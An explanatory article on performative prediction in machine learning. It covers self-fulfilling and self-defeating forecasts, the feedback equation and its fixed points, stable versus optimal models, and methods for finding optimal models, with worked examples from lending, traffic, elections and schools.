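# Performative prediction: how widely used AI advice changes what it predicts

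## How a prediction changes what it predicts

A performative prediction changes the outcome it predicts because people or institutions act on it. Bank lending is the standard example. A bank uses a statistical model to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default, and charges a higher interest rate to applicants the model rates as risky. The higher rate means larger monthly payments, so acting on the estimate makes these borrowers more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) used this example to introduce the idea to machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They pointed out that the model does not fit the outcomes that follow once the bank acts on it, because it learned from borrowers who paid the old rates.

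The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain that a performative utterance does something instead of describing something. For example, to say "I apologize" is to apologize. Predictions about people often describe something and also change it. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) lists election polls, epidemic forecasts, credit scores, online recommendations, advertising, traffic estimates, chatbots and AI assistants as examples. Even a ranked list of videos rests on estimates of what the viewer will watch, and a suggested route rests on estimates of travel time. When such a system also learns from the data its users produce, its forecasts change the world, which in turn changes its next forecasts. Over time, the forecasts may settle, swing back and forth or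 diverge.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A self-fulfilling prediction pushes the outcome towards the forecast. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a video platform. The model predicts that a visitor will like a video, so the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it and watch. The click then counts as a success for the model. Some of that success may come from knowledge of the visitor's taste, but some comes from the video's prominent position on the page.

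A self-defeating prediction (many papers write "self-negating") pushes the outcome away from the forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine drivers leaving a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. A navigation app predicts that a small country road will be faster and recommends it. So many drivers follow the advice that the country road jams and is no longer faster.

A self-defeating prediction turns out to be wrong, but preventing the predicted outcome may be the reason for making it. Some American school districts, for example, predict which high-school students are unlikely to graduate and then spend money on helping them. When one of these students graduates, the prediction counts as an error even though the school has succeeded.

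### The equation: outcome = s + k × forecast

One line of algebra covers both kinds of prediction:

outcome = s + k × forecast

The stable signal, s, is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the prediction. The feedback coefficient, k, is how far the outcome moves when the forecast moves by one unit. Hardt builds his analysis on this relation (he writes β for k) and illustrates it with the time a visitor spends watching a video. In this example, s reflects the quality of the video, which does not depend on what the platform predicts. The other term, k × forecast, is the watching time that results from the platform showing videos with high forecasts more prominently.

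Suppose 4% of a group of borrowers default when they pay the bank's lowest interest rate, and that for every percentage point of predicted risk, the bank adds enough interest to raise the default rate by half a point. Then s is 4 and k is 0.5. If the model forecasts 4%, the actual rate will be 4 + 0.5 × 4, or 6%. If it forecasts 10%, the actual rate will be 9%. A positive k means that a higher forecast leads to a higher default rate, but it does not by itself make the forecast accurate. In this example, the 4% forecast is too low and the 10% forecast is too high.

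For the country road, k is negative because a longer forecast means fewer drivers and a shorter trip. Suppose the trip would take 40 minutes if the app forecast zero minutes and everyone took the road, and each extra minute in the forecast deters enough drivers to shorten the trip by half a minute. Then s is 40 and k is −0.5. A forecast of 20 minutes produces a trip of 30 minutes. If the app then updates its forecast to 30, more drivers stay away and the trip takes 25.

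The sign of k gives the direction of the feedback, and its size gives the strength. When k is zero, the forecast does not affect the outcome. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Between 0 and 1, the outcome moves in the same direction as the forecast, but less far. Above 1, it moves further than the forecast, so a small error in the forecast causes a larger change in the outcome. Below −1, the outcome also moves further than the forecast, but in the opposite direction. Hardt regards strong feedback as normal in real systems, not as a small correction to add at the end. Its strength in any given case has to be measured.

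Hardt also works out versions in which s and k differ from case to case and change over time. In lending, for example, two extra percentage points of interest that a well-off borrower barely notices may push a poor one into default. The same forecast then has a small k for the well-off borrower and a large k for the poor one.

### Why wide use makes k larger

A traffic forecast has no visible effect on traffic if one driver reads it, but it can fill a road if it appears on every phone in the city. If each person who acts on the forecast responds in the same way, k for the whole population is one follower's response multiplied by the share of people who follow the forecast. If an app grows from 2% of drivers to 40%, and drivers respond as before, k becomes twenty times as large, even if the forecasting method hasn't changed.

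Lee and Zrnic (2026) use a model with the same structure in *Partially Performative Prediction*. They treat the data at any moment as a mixture of one part that responds to the deployed model and another that does not. If the responding part makes up a fifth of the mixture, the feedback in the whole is a fifth of the feedback in that part. They write about sources of change in the data and do not mention numbers of users, but if the responding part consists of the people who follow the model's advice, its weight in the mixture is the adoption rate.

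A prediction's effect also depends on whether people follow the same advice. If five navigation apps have equal numbers of users and make independent forecasts, a change in one app's forecast moves only a fifth of the users, but if all five use the same underlying model, their forecasts change together and move all of the users.

The straight line is a simplification. Merton's best-known example is an imaginary bank, solvent and well run, that fails because of a rumour that it is about to fail. Merton writes that the rumour has this effect only when "believed by enough depositors". The bank can survive withdrawals by a dozen worried customers, but not by a few thousand. This response is nearly flat at first and then very steep, so no single k describes all of it. The equation then works best as a local description, in which k is the steepness of the response around the current forecast.

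### How a model learns from its own effects

Training data are past cases with known answers. The bank's training data are records of earlier borrowers, which include facts such as income and payment history, called features, and whether each borrower defaulted. A model is a formula that turns features into a forecast, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in the formula. The loss is a penalty for how far a forecast is from the true answer, often the square of the difference. Training a model means searching for the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Deploying it means using it on new cases.

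Most of the theory behind this procedure assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and that the model does not affect that source. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the standard formulation of machine learning does not include feedback from model to data. The assumption is harmless for a program that reads handwritten digits, since people do not change their handwriting because of the program, but it fails for the bank's model from the first day of use.

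Engineers usually notice the problem as a loss of accuracy, and the usual remedy is retraining: they fit a new model to the data produced under the last one, deploy it and repeat. The equation shows what this does. With squared loss, plenty of data and a flexible enough formula, the best forecast for any type of case is the average outcome among past cases of that type. Each new forecast therefore equals the outcome that the previous forecast brought about:

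next forecast = s + k × last forecast

In the bank example, suppose s is 4 and k is 0.5. The first model is trained on loans made at the lowest interest rate and forecasts that 4% will default. The bank sets its interest rates using that forecast, and 6% default. The second model forecasts 6%, so the bank raises its rates, and 7% default. The third forecasts 7%, and 7.5% default. Each model is accurate for past loans but out of date as soon as the bank uses it. The error shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1 and then to 0.5. With a larger k, the errors can grow instead.

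Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed source of data with a "distribution map", a rule that assigns to each deployed model the data that arise once people respond to it. The map is broader than the one-line equation because it covers changes in who applies for a loan as well as changes in what happens to a given borrower, and a new lending model can cause both. However, it rests on the strong assumption that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when the bank deploys it or which models came before. The bank generally does not know the map and sees only the data that its current model produces.

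### Outside drift, Goodhart's law and gaming

Data also change for reasons unrelated to any model. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give an example from hospitals. An ageing population alters the mix of patients whether or not a hospital uses a model. But if a model flags patients who are likely to return soon after discharge, and nurses follow up and keep them well, the model has altered the link between the patients' features and their outcomes. Only this second change is performative. The older machine learning term "concept drift" covers changes in data over time from any source.

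The two kinds of change can look identical in the records. Suppose defaults rise in the year after the bank deploys its model. A recession or the bank's own prices could have caused the rise. If it was the recession, a model trained on the new data will work until the economy changes. But if it was the prices, the new model will change them again, which will change the data. Usually both causes contribute, which is why Lee and Zrnic built a theory that covers them together.

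Performativity also overlaps with Goodhart's law, from economics, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a model that predicts students' success partly from the number of books in the home. A family that hears of this can buy books to try to improve a child's chances of admission to university, and the number of books then becomes a weaker predictor. But performativity can also occur when nobody is aiming at a measure. The drivers on the country road are trying to get home, not to influence the app, and its forecast still fails.

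A separate line of research, called strategic classification, studies people who deliberately adapt to a known rule by changing their features before the model judges them. A patient who knows that "high-risk" patients get extra care after discharge might exaggerate his symptoms, as Fybish and Susnjak suggest. The 2020 framework includes such behaviour as a special case, since a distribution map can describe any response to a model, deliberate or not. Whether the response is deliberate still matters to someone who has to repair the system. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the bank could perhaps deal with the effect of its interest rates by predicting default separately for each rate it might charge. They consider gaming harder to fix, because when applicants change their payment habits to get a better prediction, the correlations that the model learned from old records stop holding.

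### Origins of the idea

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern described the problem in 1928. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise his argument as follows: an economic forecast with enough authority and reach will cause economic activity that changes the outcome and so invalidates the forecast. He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes's flight from Moriarty, in which each man's best move depends on what the other expects him to do, and the guessing never ends. Twenty years later Merton described the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a belief that is false at first produces the behaviour that makes it true. He mentioned its counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote. His main concern was racism in the United States. White trade unionists excluded Black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers, which left many of those workers with little choice but to take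 strikebreaking jobs. Merton also explained that such beliefs last because the prophet can cite the events as proof that he was right all along. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied to Morgenstern's pessimism by arguing that a public forecast can in principle come true despite its own effects. Researchers in statistics and machine learning took little notice of this work until 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues first circulated their paper, which set out the distribution map and proved that repeated retraining converges under certain conditions.

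## Whether a public forecast can come true

When people react to a forecast, the outcome may no longer match it. A forecaster who expects the reaction can adjust the forecast in advance, but people will then react to the adjusted forecast, which may need adjusting again. Morgenstern believed this problem made accurate economic forecasts impossible. The adjustments could instead end at a fixed point, a forecast that still matches the outcome after people have acted on it.

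Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, which can. They asked when a public prediction of prices can still prove correct. In the same year, Simon asked this about elections. All three found that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome has to stay within fixed limits and responds continuously to the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. To publish that forecast, the forecaster also has to know how people will react.

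### Why the reaction curve meets the diagonal

A square graph illustrates the argument. The horizontal axis shows the published forecast and the vertical axis shows the outcome, both from 0% to 100%. A reaction curve plots the outcome each forecast would bring about. Outcome and forecast are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so a forecast is correct wherever the curve meets this diagonal.

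At the left edge the forecast is 0% and the outcome cannot be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is 100% and the outcome cannot be higher, so the curve ends on or below it. It is impossible to join two such points without touching the diagonal, lifting the pencil or leaving the square, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner invite the reader to check. For forecasts of a single number, this is the intermediate value theorem from calculus. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used, also covers forecasts of several numbers at once, such as the vote shares of five parties.

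The argument fails if the outcome has no limits. If sellers always charged two dollars more than the published price forecast, no forecast would be right, because the reaction curve would run parallel to the diagonal. A vote share cannot always exceed the forecast by a fixed amount, because it cannot go above 100%.

### An election poll

Suppose 48% of voters would choose a candidate if nobody published a poll. A pollster then publishes a forecast of p%. With a bandwagon effect, some voters move towards the candidate who seems to be winning. If each point of forecast support above or below 50% shifts the vote by a fifth of a point in the same direction, the result is:

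votes = 48 + 0.2 × (p − 50)

If a pollster publishes the private figure of 48%, the candidate will get 47.6%. A published forecast of p% is correct if the candidate's resulting vote share, 38 + 0.2p, equals p. This gives 0.8p = 38, so p is 47.5. Publishing 47.5% lowers the candidate's share by half a point, from 48% to the forecast 47.5%.

With an underdog effect, voters move towards the candidate who is behind:

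votes = 48 − 0.2 × (p − 50)

Publishing a forecast of 48% now produces an outcome of 48.4%, and the correct forecast is about 48.3%. Both formulas have the form outcome = s + k × forecast, with k equal to 0.2 or −0.2. Whenever k is not 1, the correct forecast is s / (1 − k). For the bank's loans in the earlier example, s is 4 and k is 0.5, so the correct forecast is a default rate of 8%.

The pollster has to know whether a bandwagon or an underdog effect is at work. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies disagree about the strength of both effects. In this example, mistaking one for the other causes an error of at most one point, since the two correct forecasts are close together. If the effect were three times as strong, the correct forecast would be 45% with a bandwagon effect and 48.75% with an underdog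 effect.

### What the forecaster has to know

The theorem proves that a correct forecast exists but does not give its value, so forecasters may never find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know every equation that governs the market, including how far people will believe the forecast. The correct forecast depends on how far they believe it. If only half of the voters in the bandwagon example pay attention to the poll, k falls to 0.1 and the correct figure rises from 47.5% to about 47.8%.

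Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied an economy of interacting markets under uncertainty. He showed that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Reactions that jump

A single voter reacts abruptly to a forecast, since she either changes her vote or doesn't. But if voters have different tipping points, their total changes one vote at a time, and a forecaster can get within a vote of the result. Large jumps occur when many people share a tipping point or when one decision affects everybody.

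*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with Covid-19. Suppose officials order social distancing whenever the published probability of a large outbreak is one half or more, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. If the published probability is below one half, officials do nothing and the outbreak happens, so its true probability is 1. Otherwise its true probability is 0. The reaction curve runs along the top of the square, drops to the bottom at one half and never touches the diagonal, so no probability the forecaster could publish is correct.

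Rules that trigger action when a prediction crosses a fixed threshold are common. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes school counsellors who give students extra attention when the students' predicted probabilities fall below such a threshold.

Boeken and colleagues' remedy is to forecast the outcome separately for each possible decision. The forecaster publishes the probability of an outbreak as 1 if officials do nothing and 0 if they order distancing. Officials read both forecasts and order distancing, there is no outbreak, and both forecasts are correct. Climate scientists do something similar when they project temperatures under several emissions scenarios. The method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. If the published forecasts also frighten people into staying at home before any order, the first one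 may be wrong again.

### Several correct forecasts

A continuous reaction can also cross the diagonal more than once. For example, a bank like Merton's may be solvent but unable to repay all its depositors in the same week, and an agency may publish a forecast of the share who will withdraw their money. If the forecast is 20% or lower, only the 5% who need cash withdraw. Between 20% and 60%, each additional percentage point in the forecast leads another 2.25% of depositors to withdraw. At 60% or higher, 95% withdraw.

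This curve is roughly S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle, and it meets the diagonal at 5%, 32% and 95%. The agency's forecast comes true if it publishes any of these figures, though the bank has a quiet week at 5% and fails at 95%. At 32%, k is 2.25, so a small change in the forecast changes the share of depositors who withdraw by more than twice as much. A forecast of 33% would lead more than 34% of depositors to withdraw, and a forecast of 31% would lead fewer than 30% to do so.

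The agency's choice of number determines what happens to the bank. An agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the quiet week to the failure. Studying the depositors more closely would not help it choose a number, because they are the same people with the same habits in all three cases.

Several correct forecasts are possible only if k exceeds 1 somewhere along the curve. A continuous self-defeating reaction has exactly one, because its curve never rises and so crosses the rising diagonal only once. Palacio-Vera similarly distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In his model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is,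 even if the forecaster does not know how much people will believe the forecast. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not, so the main obstacle in that case is the forecaster's credibility.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) considers the same problem for an AI system that only answers questions. A founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Answers of 0.1 and 0.9 would each come true, and 0.8 would too, but only precariously. Whichever number the system reports, it makes a decision about the company that the founder did not ask it to make.

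Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion. The set has to remain correct if a reader narrows it down and acts on any part of it, and the system reports the smallest set that meets his conditions. He proves that such a set always exists, and that it shrinks to a single probability when the answer has no effect on the outcome. However, the system needs an estimate of how people would react to every answer it might give, which is even more than the 1954 forecaster had to know. The smallest set can also leave out some of the self-fulfilling answers. Heitzig offers a larger version that includes them all, but for the founder it would contain both 0.1 and 0.9, so it would give her little guidance.

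### What randomised forecasts repair

The forecaster can also deal with the jump in the epidemic example by choosing forecasts at random. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each time and publishes either 49% or 51%. The outbreak happens after a forecast of 49% but not after 51%. Over many epidemics, the average forecast is 50% and outbreaks follow half of the forecasts, so the forecasts are right on average, although no fixed number would have been. The two numbers can be as close together as the forecaster likes. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) proves a general result of this kind, in which a tiny amount of randomisation is enough.

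Randomising the forecast only partly solves the problem. An outbreak still follows every forecast of 49% and never follows one of 51%, so the forecasts match the outcomes only under tests that treat nearly equal forecasts in nearly the same way.

*Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) defends this weaker standard with the example of an umbrella. People respond in much the same way to similar forecasts of rain, and when they are close to undecided, it hardly matters whether they take an umbrella. Under this standard, forecasts can stay calibrated even if people see them before acting, so that, for example, events with a forecast of 30% happen about 30% of the time. But carrying an umbrella does not change the weather, whereas in the epidemic the difference between a 49% and a 51% forecast decides whether there is an outbreak.

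### Forecasts that pass every test on a list

The 1954 papers gave no practical method for finding a correct forecast. Perdomo gives one that works even if the forecaster does not know how people will react to the forecast, and even if their reaction changes abruptly as the forecast changes. Instead of requiring a single correct number, he uses a standard called outcome indistinguishability.

Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2024), in *From Fairness to Infinity*, explain this standard by comparing two worlds. In one, outcomes happen as they do in real life. In the other, a computer draws them at random using the forecast probabilities, so that a forecast of 30% produces the event 30% of the time. The forecasts pass if no test on a list chosen in advance can tell the two worlds apart. "Computationally" indistinguishable means that the list contains only tests that a computer can run in reasonable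 time. In Perdomo's version, the real outcomes include the effects of publishing the forecasts. For yes-or-no outcomes, each test amounts to one condition:

average of c × (outcome − forecast) ≈ 0

The weight c can depend on the features of the case and on the forecast. If c is always 1, the test compares the overall averages, which is the standard Perdomo attributes to the 1954 papers. If c is 1 for borrowers under thirty and 0 for everyone else, the test checks only the forecasts for young borrowers.

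The method is a form of defensive forecasting, which *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) describes as making predictions by correcting past mistakes instead of through foresight. Perdomo uses an algorithm called K29. When K29 has only the overall average to check, it adds up its past errors. If outcomes have totaled less than its forecasts, it publishes the lowest possible forecast. Otherwise, it publishes the highest.

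In the epidemic example, K29 first publishes 100%, and no outbreak happens. It then publishes 0%, and one does. The total error is back to zero, so it publishes 100% again. Forecasts and outbreaks both average 50%, so K29 passes its only test even though every forecast is as wrong as possible. It would fail a second test that weights each error by the size of the forecast. The forecasts of 0% would have no weight, so their errors would no longer offset those of the 100% forecasts, which are all too high. To pass both tests, the forecasts have to move towards 50%. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on which tests are included.

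Perdomo's result has other conditions. Outcomes must lie within fixed limits, as in 1954. The forecast may change what happens to people but not who they are, so the result doesn't cover a lending model that changes who applies for loans. The forecaster must publish forecasts, observe the outcomes and make corrections over many rounds. For each new case, the final version then uses a randomly chosen rule from those rounds. People must always react to a given forecast in the same way. For K29, the tests must also be continuous in the forecast, so they cannot have a sharp cutoff between 49.9% and 50.1%.

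With 100 tests, Perdomo's formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the average error on every test is below about 21 percentage points after 10,000 rounds, and below about 2 points after a million. Actual errors may be much smaller. In practice, a video platform can observe a million outcomes quickly, while a school has to wait years to see whether a student graduates.

### Why passing does not show that a forecast is harmless

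Perdomo also constructs a case in which forecasts pass all continuous tests and are nearly as inaccurate as possible. In a school version of this case, a student's true probability of dropping out is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a number slightly above it can come as close as desired to passing every continuous test. With these forecasts, half of the students drop out.

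If the forecaster instead publishes 0% for every student, only 1% drop out. This forecast fails a strict calibration test by one percentage point, but its average squared error is 0.01, compared with about 0.25 for the forecaster who passes. The tests compare forecasts with the outcomes that follow them, not with what would have happened under other forecasts. For the same reason, forecasts that pass can be performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data they produce gives no reason to change them.

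The forecasts near 50% also do not help the school decide which students need support. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) makes the related point that a perfectly calibrated predictor may not help rule out any outcome.

A forecast with a low error can still do harm. If the forecaster publishes a 100% dropout risk for every student, 99% of them drop out, and the average squared error is again 0.01.

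## Forecasts that match their own effects and forecasts with the lowest error

A forecaster can aim for a forecast that matches its own effects or for the one with the lowest error. The two aims led to different forecasts in the school example, but that example relied on an artificial jump in how students reacted. They also lead to different forecasts when people react smoothly and only weakly.

### The definitions

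Perdomo and colleagues defined both aims using the distribution map. Let θ (theta) be a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the data that the map assigns to them. Risk(φ, D(θ)) is then the average loss of a model φ (phi) on the data that results from deploying θ. A bank that has deployed θ can compute this risk for any φ by running φ on its existing records.

The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

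PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model θ is performatively stable if, for every available model φ,

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(φ, D(θ))

Both sides use the data that θ produced. The condition means that no other model fits those data better, so retraining would leave θ unchanged.

A model θ is performatively optimal if, for every available model φ,

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(φ, D(φ))

Here each model is evaluated on the data it would bring about. The two conditions differ only in whether they use D(θ) or D(φ). If the model has no effect on the data, these distributions are the same, and so are the conditions.

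A bank can check whether its model is stable by fitting a new model to current data and seeing whether the new one does better. The same test doesn't show whether the model is optimal, because the bank has no data from models it never deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which nothing people hear challenges what they already believe.

An optimal model can exist even when no stable model does. In the epidemic example, where officials ordered distancing at a forecast of 50% or more, no forecast was correct. No outbreak ever follows a forecast of exactly 50%, but that forecast is still optimal because its squared error, 0.25, is the lowest possible.

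### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose there are equally many cases of two types, A and B. A model with parameter θ forecasts a probability of 0.5 + θ for type A and 0.5 − θ for type B. For type A, the event actually happens with probability

0.5 + μ + ε × θ

and for type B the last two terms are subtracted instead. The number μ (mu) is what the type reveals about the outcome without any feedback, and ε is the strength of the feedback. Raising θ by one unit raises the type A forecast by one unit, so ε is both the sensitivity of the distribution map and the feedback coefficient k.

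Let μ and ε both be 0.2. A forecaster who ignores feedback sets θ to μ, or 0.20. The stable model has θ = μ / (1 − ε), or 0.25. The optimal model has θ = μ / (1 − 2ε), or about 0.333. For type A, they compare as follows:

| Model | Forecast | Actual probability | Squared mismatch | Uncertainty | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 70% | 74% | 0.0016 | 0.1924 | 0.1940 |
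| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |

The numbers for type B mirror these, so the risks are the same. The mismatch is the gap between the forecast and the actual probability. The uncertainty is the error that would remain even if the forecaster knew the actual probability. For an event with probability q, it equals q × (1 − q), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

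The optimal model forecasts 83% for an event that happens 77% of the time. It has the largest mismatch of the three, but its exaggerated forecast pushes the event's probability further from 50%. This makes the event easier to predict, which lowers the error by more than the mismatch raises it.

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) call this the error-uncertainty trade-off in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*. They show that the optimal forecast is usually biased even when the forecaster knows exactly how people will react. The bias is towards 0% or 100% when feedback is self-fulfilling, and towards 50% when it is self-defeating, because a more extreme forecast would then move the event's probability closer to 50% and make the outcome harder to predict. If ε were −0.2 in the coin example, the stable forecast for type A would be 66.7%. The optimal forecast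 would be 64.3%, and the event would then happen 67.1% of the time.

Tsoy and colleagues also compare the optimal forecaster with one who ignores feedback and repeats the last observed average. If the feedback is self-fulfilling and the world starts in equilibrium, the forecaster who ignores it makes an unbiased forecast and leaves the outcome unchanged, while the optimal forecaster makes a biased forecast and shifts the outcome. If the feedback is self-defeating, the forecaster who ignores it is more biased and shifts the outcome more. Whether optimising for accuracy distorts outcomes more than ignoring feedback therefore depends on the sign of k.

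### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts. Suppose the deployed model is φ and the forecaster is considering a switch to θ. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The part before the brackets is the new model's error on today's data. Reducing it is learning, which is what machine learning usually does. The part in brackets is how much the new model's error changes because the data changes. Reducing that is steering, which lowers error by changing the outcome rather than by learning more about it.

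In the coin example, suppose the stable model is in use and its owner considers replacing it with the optimal one. On current data, the optimal model has a higher error, 0.1944 against 0.1875, so an analyst who tested it on existing records would reject it. After deployment, its error falls by 0.0111, to 0.1833. All of its advantage over the stable model comes from steering the outcomes.

A forecaster can also steer outcomes over time. Tsoy and colleagues study forecasts that people respond to only in the following period, as when a traffic service updates its estimates faster than drivers can adapt. In this setting, a forecaster who will make only one forecast has no reason to distort it, but one who will make two gains by distorting the first. The distortion makes the first forecast less accurate but the second outcome more predictable.

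### When the matching forecast is the worst one

With weak feedback, the stable coin model was only slightly worse than the optimal one. With stronger feedback, the stable forecast can have the highest expected error of any forecast. Suppose an event has probability 0.2 + 0.6p when the published forecast is p. A forecast of 50% is exactly right, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, and its expected squared error is 0.25. A forecast of 0% makes the event happen 20% of the time, and a forecast of 100% makes it happen 80% of the time. Both have an expected squared error of 0.20.

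The expected squared error in this example is 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p². It is highest at 50%, which is the only forecast that matches its own effects. More generally, when the reaction is a straight line, the coefficient of p² is 1 − 2k. If k is below one half, the graph of the error is a valley, and the best forecast is at the bottom. If k is above one half, the graph is an arch, and the best forecast is always 0% or 100%.

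*Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) uses a version of this example with two types of case, where the type is unrelated to the outcome until a model uses it. Suppose students' ID numbers at a school have no connection with dropping out, and students react to forecasts as above. The accurate forecast is 50% for everyone. If the school instead forecasts 100% for odd numbers and 0% for even ones, 80% of odd-numbered students and 20% of even-numbered students drop out. The ID number now predicts dropping out, and the model's error is lower than that of the accurate forecast.

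Retraining would undo this and increase the error at every step. A new model trained on the records from the 100% and 0% forecasts predicts 80% and 20%. Its error on those records is 0.16, which looks like an improvement on 0.20. Once the school deploys it, students react to the milder forecasts and the error rises to 0.232. The next model forecasts 68% and 32%, and its error in use is 0.244. With further retraining, the forecasts approach 50% for everyone and the error approaches 0.25.

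Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that this can happen even with a well-behaved loss. They constructed problems in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all available models, and its disadvantage can be made arbitrarily large. In their construction, as in the school, there is a range of feedback strengths at which retraining settles on the worst model. The range starts at half the strength at which retraining stops settling. They also showed that at feedback strengths below this range, performative risk is valley-shaped if the distribution map meets a further regularity condition.

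A valley does not guarantee that the stable model is a good one. In another of their examples, the forecast affects how widely outcomes vary but not their average. Suppose outcomes average 10 whatever the forecast, and their standard deviation equals the forecast. The stable forecast is 10, since it matches the average, and its expected squared error is 100. A forecast of 5 misses the average by 5 but halves the standard deviation, so its expected squared error is only 50. Retraining with squared loss would never find this forecast, because each round sets the new forecast to the average of the records.

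### How far apart the two can be

Perdomo and colleagues proved a limit on the distance between any stable model and any optimal one:

distance between their parameters ≤ 2Lε / γ

L is the most the loss on one case can change per unit of change in the data. The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data distribution can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters. The "earth mover's distance" measures this shift. It treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures how much earth would have to move, and how far, to turn one pile into the other. Gamma (γ) describes how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best value on fixed data.

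To derive the limit, let d be the distance between the two models. On the stable model's data, the optimal model has a loss at least γd²/2 higher, because the stable model fits those data best and the loss curves upwards away from it. When the optimal model replaces the stable one, the data change, and this change must lower the optimal model's loss by at least that much. The data shift by at most εd, which can lower the loss by at most Lεd. So γd²/2 cannot exceed Lεd, and d cannot exceed 2Lε/γ.

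In the first coin example, L is 1, because changing an outcome from "no" to "yes" changes the squared error by at most 1. With ε = 0.2 and γ = 2, the limit is 0.2. The optimal forecast for type A therefore lies within 20 percentage points of the stable 75%, and the true distance is about 8 points. In the school example, ε and the limit are both 0.6. The limit is uninformative there, because every possible forecast is within 60 points of 50%.

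The bound is informative when it is much smaller than the range of possible parameters. That requires weak feedback and a loss that curves sharply but changes little with the data (a small L). Miller and colleagues point out that L is often so large that the bound is useless, as happens in their worst-case construction.

### How forecasters search for the optimum

To find the optimal model, a bank can try to learn the distribution map, or it can deploy models and compare their errors directly. Both methods require trial deployments.

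Miller and colleagues' two-stage method starts by estimating how forecasts affect outcomes. In the coin example, the forecaster could publish 60% for some type A cases and 80% for others. The event would happen 72% of the time in the first group and 76% in the second. A 20-point difference in the forecast moved the outcome by 4 points, so k is 0.2, and s is 0.72 − 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.6. The forecaster can then calculate the error of every possible forecast without publishing each one, and find that 83% has the lowest error. For models with many parameters, the forecaster deploys a series of models with randomly chosen parameters and estimates how the data change with each parameter. The forecaster also collects data under a model with all parameters set to zero, to see what happens without feedback.

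This works well if the assumed form of the map is right. If the real reaction is curved and the forecaster fits a straight line, the chosen model may remain wrong however many cases they collect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that an imperfect map can still be the better choice when data are scarce, because methods that assume little about the map need more data.

One such method is local search. The forecaster deploys slightly altered versions of the current model, sees which has the lowest error, and moves in that direction. This finds the optimum if performative risk is valley-shaped, but otherwise the search can get stuck. Local search also needs far more data than the two-stage method. In Miller and colleagues' analysis, the number of cases it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters and with the square of the required precision, whereas the number for the two-stage method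 grows in proportion to each. For a model with 100 parameters and a permitted excess error of 0.01, local search needs on the order of 100 million cases and the two-stage method 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

They also compared the methods in a simulation that used real credit records and modelled applicants' reactions with formulas. With weak feedback, both methods produced clearly more accurate models than retraining did. The two-stage method needed a few thousand cases, while local search had not finished after a million. With very strong feedback, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, and local search failed despite extensive tuning. The simulation favoured the two-stage method because the simulated applicants' reactions were linear, as that method assumes.

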